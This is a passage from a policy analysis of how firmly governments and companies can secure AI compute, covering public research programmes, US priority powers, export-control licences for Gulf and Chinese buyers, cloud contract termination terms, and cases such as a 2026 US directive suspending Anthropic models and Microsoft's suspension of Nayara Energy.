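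The record is more precise for the machine's small first phase. Almost 60 projects used around 100,000 chip-hours there in early 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. That is an average of about 1,700 chip-hours per project, or eight chips running for nine days. If the university published the number of projects and chip-hours for each group of users on the full machine, outsiders could check most of the roadmap's promises.

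There is little evidence that the AI Security Institute has dedicated access to Isambard-AI. The podcast discusses two of the institute's projects on the machine, so the institute has clearly used it, but the projects alone don't show whether it has a reserved share or how large that share is.

In April 2026 the UK government named six start-ups that would receive access to compute through its Sovereign AI Unit, which caps each start-up at 1 million chip-hours. Together the six could receive at most 6 million, or 13% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year if every chip ran continuously. In June, Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported more than 200 applications for over 67 million chip-hours in three months, which is 1.4 times that yearly maximum. The time is free, so some applicants may have asked for more than they needed.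 The announcement doesn't give the number of hours available before or after the doubling.

Even a published award can overstate what users receive. UKRI's *AIRR Innovator route* holds back the full number of hours until a project has shown that its plans are feasible and can scale up. The UK government's *Cloud access call*, a pilot under the same programme that was open for one week in July 2026, gives winners credits to spend with approved cloud companies, which is a weaker right than time on AIRR's own machines.

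### Programmes elsewhere

The European Union has much larger plans. According to *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025), a policy brief from the think tank interface, they include 19 "AI factories", public computing centres for researchers, start-ups and smaller companies. Each would have up to 25,000 H100-equivalents, for a total of at most 475,000. Five "gigafactories" would have at least 100,000 each, or at least 500,000 in total. The EU expects to pay about a third of the gigafactories' capital cost from a €20 billion fund, and other investors would have to cover the rest.

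Investors may also affect who gets to use a gigafactory. One way to fill such a site is to sign an "anchor customer", usually a leading AI developer, that takes most of the capacity for years. Smaller users would then share the rest, as in Country A. Sieker doubts that Europe can do this because it has only one such developer, the French company Mistral, and recommends serving many smaller clients instead. That would leave more room for universities and start-ups, but without a large committed customer, the site could struggle to cover its costs.

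European researchers can already apply for free time on the EU's shared supercomputers, and so can companies that agree to publish their results (Nagar and Eaves, *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, 2025). AndroGuider's *Unbabel Among First AI Startups to Win Millions of GPU Training Hours* (2024) records an award of 8 million chip-hours to four start-ups, or 2 million each if split equally. This award is better evidence of access than any target for the gigafactories, but it predates the AI factories and doesn't show how they divide their time.

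The United States has the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which combines time on government supercomputers with cloud credits and other company donations. Nagar and Eaves put its capacity in August 2025 at about 3.77 exaFLOPS (billions of billions of operations a second), or roughly 5,000 H100s. They don't give the precision of those operations, and at the 8-bit speed that Epoch AI uses for the H100, 3.77 exaFLOPS would equal only about 1,900 chips. Either figure is tiny for a country with so many universities. The pilot's capacity also depends partly on what companies choose to donate. Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026*, a guide from a company that helps applicants, counts 28 industry partners, up from 26 in the earlier account. The number of partners is weak evidence of access because it doesn't show how many hours each one supplied.

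India's AI Mission includes a cloud marketplace for researchers, students and entrepreneurs, which Nagar and Eaves described in August 2025 as still at an early stage. A marketplace can connect buyers with chips in many private data centres, so its headline total may be large even if no chips are set aside for public research. To test a claim about access in India, a reader would need to know how many hours users bought through the marketplace and the price they paid after any subsidy.

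The best evidence for South Korea is the state-backed A.X K1 run. It shows actual use by one company, but not whether a university could get even a thousand hours of compute.

| Programme | Main promise | Best evidence of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, AI Research Resource | Twentyfold expansion by 2030; dedicated access for two government bodies | 6,472 chips running in April 2026; about 1,000 projects on Isambard-AI in a year |
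| EU, AI factories and gigafactories | 19 factories and five gigafactories | 8 million chip-hours to four start-ups in 2024, on older machines |
| United States, NAIRR pilot | Free compute for researchers and educators | Estimated capacity in August 2025 |
| India, AI Mission | Marketplace for cloud compute | A marketplace at an early stage in August 2025 |
| South Korea, state-backed models | Support for domestic AI models | One training run of 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours |

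The rows don't support a ranking of countries because they measure different things. For example, an hour on an Intel chip in Cambridge is not equivalent to an hour on an H100. Britain looks best partly because its ministers have to answer written questions about chip counts, which makes those counts public.

### Emergency priority powers

A government may also be able to use the law to move its orders to the front of the queue. The US Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, lets federal agencies attach a priority rating to a purchase. The purchasing agency must first decide that the purchase is necessary or appropriate for national defence and belongs to an approved programme, according to the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the American military. The purchasing agency then rates the order DO, for general defence programmes, or DX, for the most urgent ones, which take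 priority over DO orders. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026) explains that the supplier must fill a rated order even if that makes it harder to meet earlier unrated ones. A new rated order can therefore take priority over an unrated one placed years earlier.

The public record contains proposals and related measures but no priority rating on AI compute. One may still exist, because agencies don't announce every rated order. According to Cowan's *The Soldier's Servant*, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a DX rating in 2024 as part of a national programme to build highly capable AI. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware (*US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*) relayed a Washington Post report that Pentagon leaders had considered using the Defense Production Act to press Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive.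 One unnamed official said they could force Nvidia to shift production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the discussions took place, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*.

Headlines about data centres can be misleading. Sheridan Express' *President Invokes Defense Production Act on Energy Infrastructure, Including Data Centers* (2026) describes a decision that President Trump signed on 20 April, one of a group under Section 303 of the Act, which deals with expanding production. *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*, an analysis by the law firm Foley & Lardner, explains that these decisions don't directly require companies to do anything. They may lead to new funding for projects, but they don't give the government any chip-hours.

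A March 2026 order is closer to a priority power. It let the Department of Energy intervene directly in contracts for energy needs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. That could affect compute indirectly, for instance if a data centre's transformers had to wait behind a rated order from a power company. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have steadily stretched the meaning of "national defense". If so, a future rating on AI compute would not need a new law. Most of the Defense Production Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so a reader should check that they are still in force.

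Suppose Country A's operator is American and a US agency places a rated order for 15,000 of its chips. The operator could first take the 12,150 on-demand and interruptible chips. The other 2,850 would have to come from chips reserved for the foreign company or the national programmes, neither of which has a rated order. The Act is less certain to apply to chips in Country A than to chips in the United States, and the operator might prefer to fill the order from an American site.

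The Commerce Department may also authorise foreign governments to place rated orders, case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System Program (DPAS)*. The Department of Defense, Homeland Security or Energy must first find that the request would promote American national defence. With Commerce's authorisation, Country A's government could in principle use a rated order to get chips or servers ahead of other customers.

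## Export-control permission and its conditions

Country A's cluster runs on chips from an American company, so the importer may have needed the US government's permission to bring them in. Since November 2026 the operator may also need permission to rent them out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, grants both permissions. A signed contract is of little use to a tenant if BIS refuses a licence that the rental requires.

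### When a chip needs a licence

US export controls cover most advanced AI chips, even those made in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made chip that depends on American technology can fall under these controls, and it remains subject to them after a foreign company builds it into a server. An exporter has to check the destination, the recipient's ownership, the intended use and whether the recipient is on a US blacklist.

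BIS sorts destinations into lettered country groups. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain allies and close partners, and Group D contains countries of concern. Within Group D, D:4 is for missile technology and D:5 is for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 unless that country is also in A:5 or A:6. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists the countries this covered when BIS widened the requirement that year. They included Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Vietnam and Kazakhstan, and the controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

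In November 2026 BIS extended its chip licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip its own site in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company needs one. Malaysia's chip count could rise quickly without local firms finding it easier to buy chips.

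Under the headquarters rule, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever outside the United States the chips are going. If Country A were a close American ally, a local firm could import chips without a licence, but a Chinese company's local subsidiary would need one. Megaspeed, the Singapore importer with possible Chinese ties, would fall under the rule if its ultimate parent turned out to be Chinese.

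BIS can also require a licence because of how a buyer will use the chips, for example to support military intelligence in certain countries. These end-use and end-user rules are in Part 744 of the export regulations, and they can apply even when exports to the destination would not otherwise need a licence.

A licence exception lets exporters ship goods without applying for a licence each time, provided they meet its conditions. One of the most useful is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers some military, satellite and industrial goods. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, STA applies only if the item, destination, use and every party qualify. A country's eligibility for a licence exception is therefore weak evidence that any particular organisation there can get chips.

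### Enforcement since the guidance of May 2026

The headquarters rule was in doubt for a year. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the most powerful chips almost anywhere. It also absorbed the headquarters rule for those chips. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new requirements, some exporters asked whether the headquarters rule still applied.

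BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that it was still enforcing the headquarters rule in every destination outside the United States, because the rule was older than the Diffusion Rule. In June, BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covered servers containing the chips. Wise (2026), in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*, advises exporters to trace who ultimately owns each customer. Because of the year of confusion, some chips in Chinese-owned data centres outside China may have arrived without the licence the law required.

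After the guidance, BIS enforced the licence requirement for the most powerful chips on shipments to the listed D-group countries and on shipments to companies from D:5 countries or Macau anywhere abroad. That lasted less than six months. According to Morgan Lewis, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule. In November BIS rescinded the rule and issued new controls in its place.

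The November rule has been in force since the 19th. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement within the government (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The rule is an interim final rule, so BIS may still revise it after taking comments until 19 January 2027. Any claim about what a country may import needs a date, because an accurate statement from October could be wrong in December.

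### The July 2026 rule on the United Arab Emirates

Until July 2026 the UAE was in group D:4, so chip shipments there needed a licence. BIS then moved it to A:5, alongside close allies. That would normally have removed the licence requirement, but the rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, keeps it and exempts named recipients, called approved entities. They are listed in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the regulations. For a shipment to be exempt, every end user and the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) must be on the list, but the purchaser and any middlemen need not be.

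Paragraph (a) allows "government agencies of the UAE, including the Ministry of Defense and Armed Forces" to import servers without a licence. The approval does not cover state-owned corporations, or contractors and grantees of government agencies. This exclusion is large because state-linked companies do much of the UAE's AI work. The supplement does not specify whether the agencies of a single emirate count. This matters for the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, whose lead sponsor is a department of the emirate.

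Paragraph (b) approves G42 and Core42 for chips but not for STA. Their entries set no limit on the number of chips. Under Note 2 to the paragraph, the approval "shall automatically expire on April 6, 2027" unless BIS issues a later notice.

*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, an analysis from the law firm Skadden (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), gives a different date, 10 April. The difference probably comes from counting 270 days from different starting points. Counting from 10 July, when the rule took effect, gives 6 April, while counting from 14 July, when BIS published it, gives 10 April. Morgan Lewis mentions the 270 days but at one point places them after 6 April, which would extend the approval until January 2028. The supplement and the preamble both give 6 April, so that is the date to use.

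The two passages differ on how the companies could keep their status. Under the preamble, which explains the rule, they must apply to BIS if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline. Under Note 2, which is part of the regulation itself, the approval ends on 6 April unless BIS announces otherwise. The note doesn't mention becoming a US company, so restructuring might not be enough without a notice from BIS. The rule also doesn't define a US company. EnterpriseAM, a business news service that covers the Gulf, quotes the political economist June Park on possibilities including moving headquarters, coming under an American parent or changing shareholders. Park expects Abu Dhabi to hold on to the status instead of restructuring for it.

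Paragraph (c) approves Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries. They may receive chips and use STA, which covers equipment such as thermal cameras for data centre security. Their entries have no expiry date, so these American companies have a more durable permission to put chips in the UAE than the UAE's own leading AI companies do. OpenAI and Oracle are partners in Stargate UAE.

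MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, still needs a licence. It appears only in the preamble, where BIS says it intends to "favorably review" the fund's licence applications. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, so the list could be longer by the time a reader checks it.

Approval also doesn't override Part 744, which is outside the supplement, so sending an approved entity chips for a use that the end-use rules restrict still requires a licence. The rule does not mention cloud customers, so it is less clear whether a university that rents time from Core42 counts as an end user that must be on the list, and a cautious exporter would ask BIS.

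### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS monitors. *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit, says that people familiar with the deals would not describe the specific security conditions, so an outsider can't tell whether Humain is meeting them. The number of chips is also unclear, because a GB300, like a GB200, may mean one chip or two.

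The two companies began with the same allowance, but G42 has since joined the UAE list, with no numerical limit. Humain still has a licence for a particular recipient and product, which the US government can revoke. Park told EnterpriseAM that it "may be ephemeral". G42's status also has an end date, only four months away, which makes the difference between the two companies smaller.

Qatar's approval is much larger. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) describes a deal to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of chips (SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI). Wilkins, a Wall Street Journal reporter, writes that of 300,000 chips, up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centres in Qatar and the rest to QAI, the state-owned AI company.

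If the American companies take their full share, QAI gets 100,000 chips, about three times the 35,000 approved for Humain. Wilkins instead compares the full 300,000 with the 35,000 that the United States had approved for each of the other two countries, which makes Qatar's deal look almost nine times as large. That comparison is less fair because each earlier approval covered only one local company. Wilkins also describes the 2025 approvals as authorising "each state" to buy chips, but Commerce named G42 and Humain, so a Saudi university or ministry could not use Humain's licence to order its own.

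Qatar hosts the 200,000 chips in American-owned data centres, but a Qatari ministry would need a contract with the owner to use them.

| Recipient | Form of permission | Stated quantity | End date in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Approved entity, no licence needed | No limit | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Approved entity, no licence needed | No limit | 6 April 2027 |
| Eight US companies, for sites in the UAE | Approved entity, no licence needed | No limit | None |
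| MGX | Licence needed, with favourable review | Depends on the licence | Depends on the licence |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Approval with undisclosed security conditions | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents | Depends on the licence |
| QAI, Qatar | Approval under the November 2026 deal | 100,000 if US companies take their full share | Depends on the licence |

### Permission to buy and delivery

The number of chips approved for export is the most the buyer can purchase. The buyer may order fewer, the supplier may have none to sell, or the data centre may not be ready. China is the clearest example because a committee of the US House of Representatives published figures that the government normally keeps confidential.

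In January 2026 BIS began to review applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, a laboratory must test every shipment, and the buyer must screen remote users.

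Companies sought permission for 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter. These figures come from The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, which lists 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. It was unclear how many of the approved chips had reached China. Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s there despite holding some licences. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), a German news digest, reports that Kessler told the committee in July that very few chips had been delivered, and that China itself had initially blocked the imports. Adding all 879,000 chips to China's total would probably overstate it by several hundred thousand.

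The same caution applies to Humain's 35,000 and Qatar's 300,000, because a Commerce press release is evidence of permission, not delivery. A supplier's plans are even weaker evidence. Wilkins also reports Nvidia's statement that its partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, but that statement establishes neither permission nor delivery.

### Permission to keep using installed chips

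Once chips are in a data centre, the owner can usually keep running them without further permission. BIS wrote in the May 2026 guidance that genuine data centre operators who might hold chips without a required licence, but otherwise followed the regulations, did not have to stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of these chips "until further notice". This tolerance is weaker than a licence because BIS can withdraw it by notice.

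The November rule also made the status of installed chips less secure. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the operator changes who uses them. BIS treats a switch to a restricted use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence even though no hardware moves. According to WilmerHale, this applies to anyone who holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them, and data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

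Suppose Country A's operator imported its chips lawfully and rents 24,300 of them to an American company. When the lease ends, the operator rents them to a Chinese-owned company on the same terms. The chips haven't moved, but the operator now needs a BIS licence. Suppliers that ship covered chips without a licence must warn recipients of this requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The warning should be in the delivery paperwork, so the paperwork is useful to request.

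### Renting to companies that cannot buy

For years, a Chinese company that could not import a particular chip model could often rent access to it abroad. BIS's published position was that providing computing capacity is a service, which falls outside the regulations because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that companies from restricted countries had been able to use advanced chips this way, including in South-East Asia.

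The practice carried some legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud company that would train AI models for Chinese firms was a "red flag" for possible military use. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) adds that a foreign company training models that could support such uses might be placed on the Entity List, the main US export blacklist. These warnings did not amount to a general ban on rental.

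**What the law requires now.** Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau more than a set amount of compute. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that roughly multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100 at 8 bits:

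`TPP per chip = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832`
`Chips at the limit = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758`

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. For the newer B200, it is around 300. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's capacity among connected sites, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together.

If Country A's chips were H100s, a Chinese company could rent up to about 757 of them without a licence, so 24,300 would be 32 times the limit. Running 757 H100s for a year provides 6.6 million chip-hours, more than twice what SK Telecom used to train A.X K1. The law firms summarise the calculation slightly differently. WilmerHale's account implies that BIS adds up the compute that all restricted companies receive at a site, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)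 describes compute for a single company. An operator with several small Chinese customers would need to find out which method BIS uses before relying on the limit.

The rule still applies when a deal goes through a middleman. It also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. An exporter must ask the data centre what checks it makes on who owns its customers. If the data centre won't answer, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use. Compute that only runs commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products or videos to show a user, is exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

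Data centres that were already selling more than the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that the requirements take effect in 90 days, but the law firms agree that the rule is already in force and that the 90 days apply only to existing services.

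BIS also maintains that the headquarters rule already covered some rentals. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's view that a shipment is "for" a Chinese company if that company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the data centre's compute. In Country A, the foreign tenant holds 60% of the usable chips. If the tenant were Chinese and the exporter had known of the plan, BIS would consider the shipment a violation unless the exporter had a licence. Nvidia told data centre operators in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. An operator that met this condition would comply with the older rule, but if it had 10,000 H100s, it could still exceed the new limit several times over.

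The best public evidence that companies rent this way is a cancelled contract. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI developer, recently called off a $150 million deal to lease Nvidia B300 chips as the rules tightened. The deal is good evidence that a Chinese company could arrange a large rental of chips more advanced than the H200s that BIS was licensing for China, but not that Moonshot used the chips.

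Other evidence is less direct. According to HeadTopics, BIS refused applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The applications show that the two companies wanted a lot of compute in the region, but not how much they rented there. Tom's Hardware mentions that B300 chips were found in a data centre that China Telecom used, but does not establish whether the company rented them lawfully. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis called ByteDance a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. Patel follows the industry closely but gave no contract or chip count.

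Together these reports make it very likely that Chinese companies have rented advanced chips abroad on a large scale, but they are not enough to establish a total. Better figures may come from licence applications before the February deadline, if Congress publishes them, or from Malaysia, whose trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

The November rule may be open to legal challenge, because BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access and then issued the rule without it. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a blog post by a data centre contractor. It has not become law, and it will lapse in early January 2027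 unless the outgoing Congress passes it. WilmerHale doubts whether existing law supports every part of the rule. If a court shared those doubts, some rentals that now need a licence could become lawful again without one.

A separate bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block exports of AI chips to China. Brian Mast, who chairs the committee that published the licence figures, introduced it. HeadTopics describes the bill as covering chip sales to China, so a Chinese company's rental in Malaysia would still depend on the BIS rule.

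## How long access lasts and who can end it

Suppose Country A's science ministry signs a two-year contract for the national programmes' 4,050 chips, on the best of the terms compared earlier: reserved chips that rank above the foreign company's. If every chip ran without a break, the contract would supply:

`4,050 chips × 24 hours × 730 days = 70,956,000 chip-hours`

But the contract also lets the operator cancel for any reason on 90 days' notice, the same period that applies to most of Anthropic's commitments to xAI. Firm access is the access a user would keep if every other party used its right to withdraw as early as it could. If the operator gave notice on the day the service started, the ministry would get:

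`4,050 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 8,748,000 chip-hours`

That is 12% of the first figure. The other 62 million hours depend on the operator choosing to continue.

The notice period starts only when notice is given, so if a year passes without it, the ministry has had up to 35 million chip-hours and can still count on the next 8.7 million. It may well end up with all 71 million, but it should base its promises to others on the 8.7 million. A 73-day training run, like A.X K1's, would finish with 17 days to spare if notice came the day it began. A hospital that built a permanent service on the chips might have three months to move it.

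### Five time limits

The table lists the limits on the ministry's access other than the contract term and the notice period, with invented figures for Country A.

| Time limit | Time left | Would its end stop the ministry's jobs? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's notice period | 90 days | Yes |
| Operator's US approval to import chips | 120 days | No, but it would stop new deliveries |
| Contract term | 730 days | Yes |
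| The site's electricity contract | 1,095 days | Yes, unless the operator renews it |
| Useful life of the chips | About 5 years | Gradually |

The firm period is the shortest limit that would stop the jobs, which here is 90 days. The import approval rarely sets it, because chips already in the building can normally keep running. When G42's approval ends in April 2027, for example, the company would lose a way to buy more chips but keep the ones it has. Permission sets the firm period when the service itself needs a licence. Data centres that already sell more than the new US limit to Chinese-owned companies have until 17 February 2027 to get one. On 5 December 2026, that left their tenants 74 days, less than a 90-day notice period.

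A tenant usually can't see the operator's electricity contract or building lease, so it should ask when each one ends. A site that runs on temporary gas turbines may have power only for as long as the turbines' permit lasts.

Operators have more reason to remove chips as they age, though there is no fixed date for doing so. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply about 80% more compute per megawatt in 2025 than in 2023, so an operator with a fixed power supply could gain a lot by replacing older equipment. Long contracts therefore need a rule for replacing equipment. Microsoft offers five-year reservations on some cloud machines, with a 35% fee for early termination. It also keeps the right to move customers to a newer version of its HB machines, which use ordinary processors rather than AI chips. Nvidia's agreement with CoreWeave, which Bloomberg Law dates to April 2023, runs through 2032,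 when a chip from the first year would be nine years old.

### Clauses that end access early

A termination-for-convenience clause lets a party end a contract without giving a reason. The standard customer agreement of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, was last updated in June and lets AWS end the contract "for any reason by providing you at least 30 days’ advance notice" (AWS, 2026). On those terms, Country A's ministry would have only 2,916,000 firm chip-hours, or 4% of the total. AWS normally gives much longer notice, 12 months, before it drops an important feature that a customer uses. It may also change the agreement, including the 30-day notice period, by posting a new version.

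CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI is much firmer. Under the published text, either company can end it only for cause, such as insolvency or a serious breach that the other side fails to fix, although redacted passages could add other grounds. If Country A's contract had the same terms, all 70,956,000 chip-hours would be firm in the sense used here. The table compares the main ways access can end under the two agreements.

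| Event | AWS standard terms | CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier wants to leave | 30 days' notice | No such right in the published text |
| Customer breaks the rules | Immediate suspension for a material breach | Suspension only for unpaid bills, after a warning |
| Government intervenes | Immediate termination to comply with "requests of governmental entities" | Suspension only under a binding order or demand, for as long as it lasts |
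| War or power failure | No liability | No liability if CoreWeave could not reasonably avoid the problem; OpenAI stops paying and may leave after 30 days |
| Contract has ended | 30 days to retrieve data, but not if AWS ended it for cause or at a government's request | Service continues for a transition period of undisclosed length |

AWS can also suspend a customer if it reasonably determines that the customer's use "could subject us, our affiliates, or any third party to liability". Microsoft's *Online Subscription Agreement* of March 2019, which is still on its website, is narrower. It gives five grounds for suspension and normally requires notice. If the customer has not fixed the problem after 60 days, Microsoft may end the subscription and delete the customer's data. CoreWeave, by contrast, cannot terminate OpenAI's contract even if OpenAI uses the service unlawfully, and can only claim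 compensation.

Sanctions clauses can extend one government's decisions to customers in another country. AWS customers guarantee that neither they nor their owners are on a sanctions list of the United Nations, the United States, the European Union or any EU member state. A company in a country that has imposed no sanctions could be in breach of its contract because the EU sanctioned its main shareholder.

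Force majeure clauses excuse a party that fails to perform because of events beyond its control. AWS's clause covers power outages, embargoes, government orders and war, so a customer whose cluster loses electricity may have no claim for the lost time. AWS also limits its total liability to what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months.

The calculation is more useful if it counts only the rights that a party can use without a reason. Counting these conditional clauses as well would reduce firm access to zero for almost everyone, since a government could make a request today. They should be listed next to the result, with the name of whoever decides that the condition is met. For Country A's ministry, the full entry would be 8,748,000 firm chip-hours, subject to an order from the US government (the operator is American), a suspension by the operator, or the loss of the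 site.

### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

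*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the letter imposed a licence requirement under export control law and that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks and usually had no claim under their contracts. On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards, 19 days after the shutdown.

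Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that the flaws this exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too, but it complied. The letter contained no details of the security concern, so Anthropic's account of the reasons is one-sided.

The directive concerned models, not compute, so Country A's ministry would have kept all 4,050 of its chips. A laboratory using those chips to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, could have carried on as before. But one that used Fable through Anthropic's service would have lost access to it, however many chips the country had.

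For compute, the case mainly shows how quickly the US government can act. It published no criteria, made no exception for allies at first, and relied on the same export regulations that cover chips. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation. Foreign use of American software over the internet had not generally counted as an export. The directive treated it as one, and the November rule later took a similar step for rented chips. But the directive does not show that the United States has cut off an ally's rented chips, or that it would.

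An order against one tenant of a cluster would probably affect fewer uninvolved users, because the operator knows who its large tenants are and can close a single account. The operator of a shared research machine with users of many nationalities might have Anthropic's problem on a smaller scale.

A government that orders access cut off also needs someone to carry out the order. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways to control AI through hardware and ranks locks built into the chips among the least mature. Ansari cites one estimate that these locks would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with them would take another four years to become common. For now, governments have to act through operators, suppliers and courts. A ministry that owns and runs its chips is therefore harder to cut off than one that rents them, although it still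 depends on suppliers for spare parts and software updates.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy is an Indian company with about 8% of the country's oil refining capacity. Russia's state-controlled oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it, and the European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. Microsoft then suspended its services to the company. Employees lost their Outlook email and Teams accounts, and Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data despite having paid for its licences. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian email provider, which could not recover messages stored on Microsoft's cloud.

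Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, but reports differ on when it had cut them off. Reuters' sources, in the Outlook Business article, said it was 22 July. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* (2025) gives 28 July. The earlier date is more likely, because by 28 July Nayara had already sued and the Delhi High Court had issued a notice to Microsoft. The outage therefore probably lasted eight days.

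The judge let Nayara withdraw its petition because the services were back, and left it free to return to court if the problem recurred, as Thyagarajan reported in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. Nayara nevertheless announced that the court had disposed of the case in its favour. The Delhi High Court's short order of 6 August, *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation India Pvt Ltd* (2025), allowed Nayara to send Microsoft further complaints and required Microsoft to address them. Neither decision settled whether the suspension was lawful. Nayara had argued that no American or Indian law required Microsoft to apply European sanctions in India. Microsoft's public statement mentioned only its talks with the EU about "service continuity".

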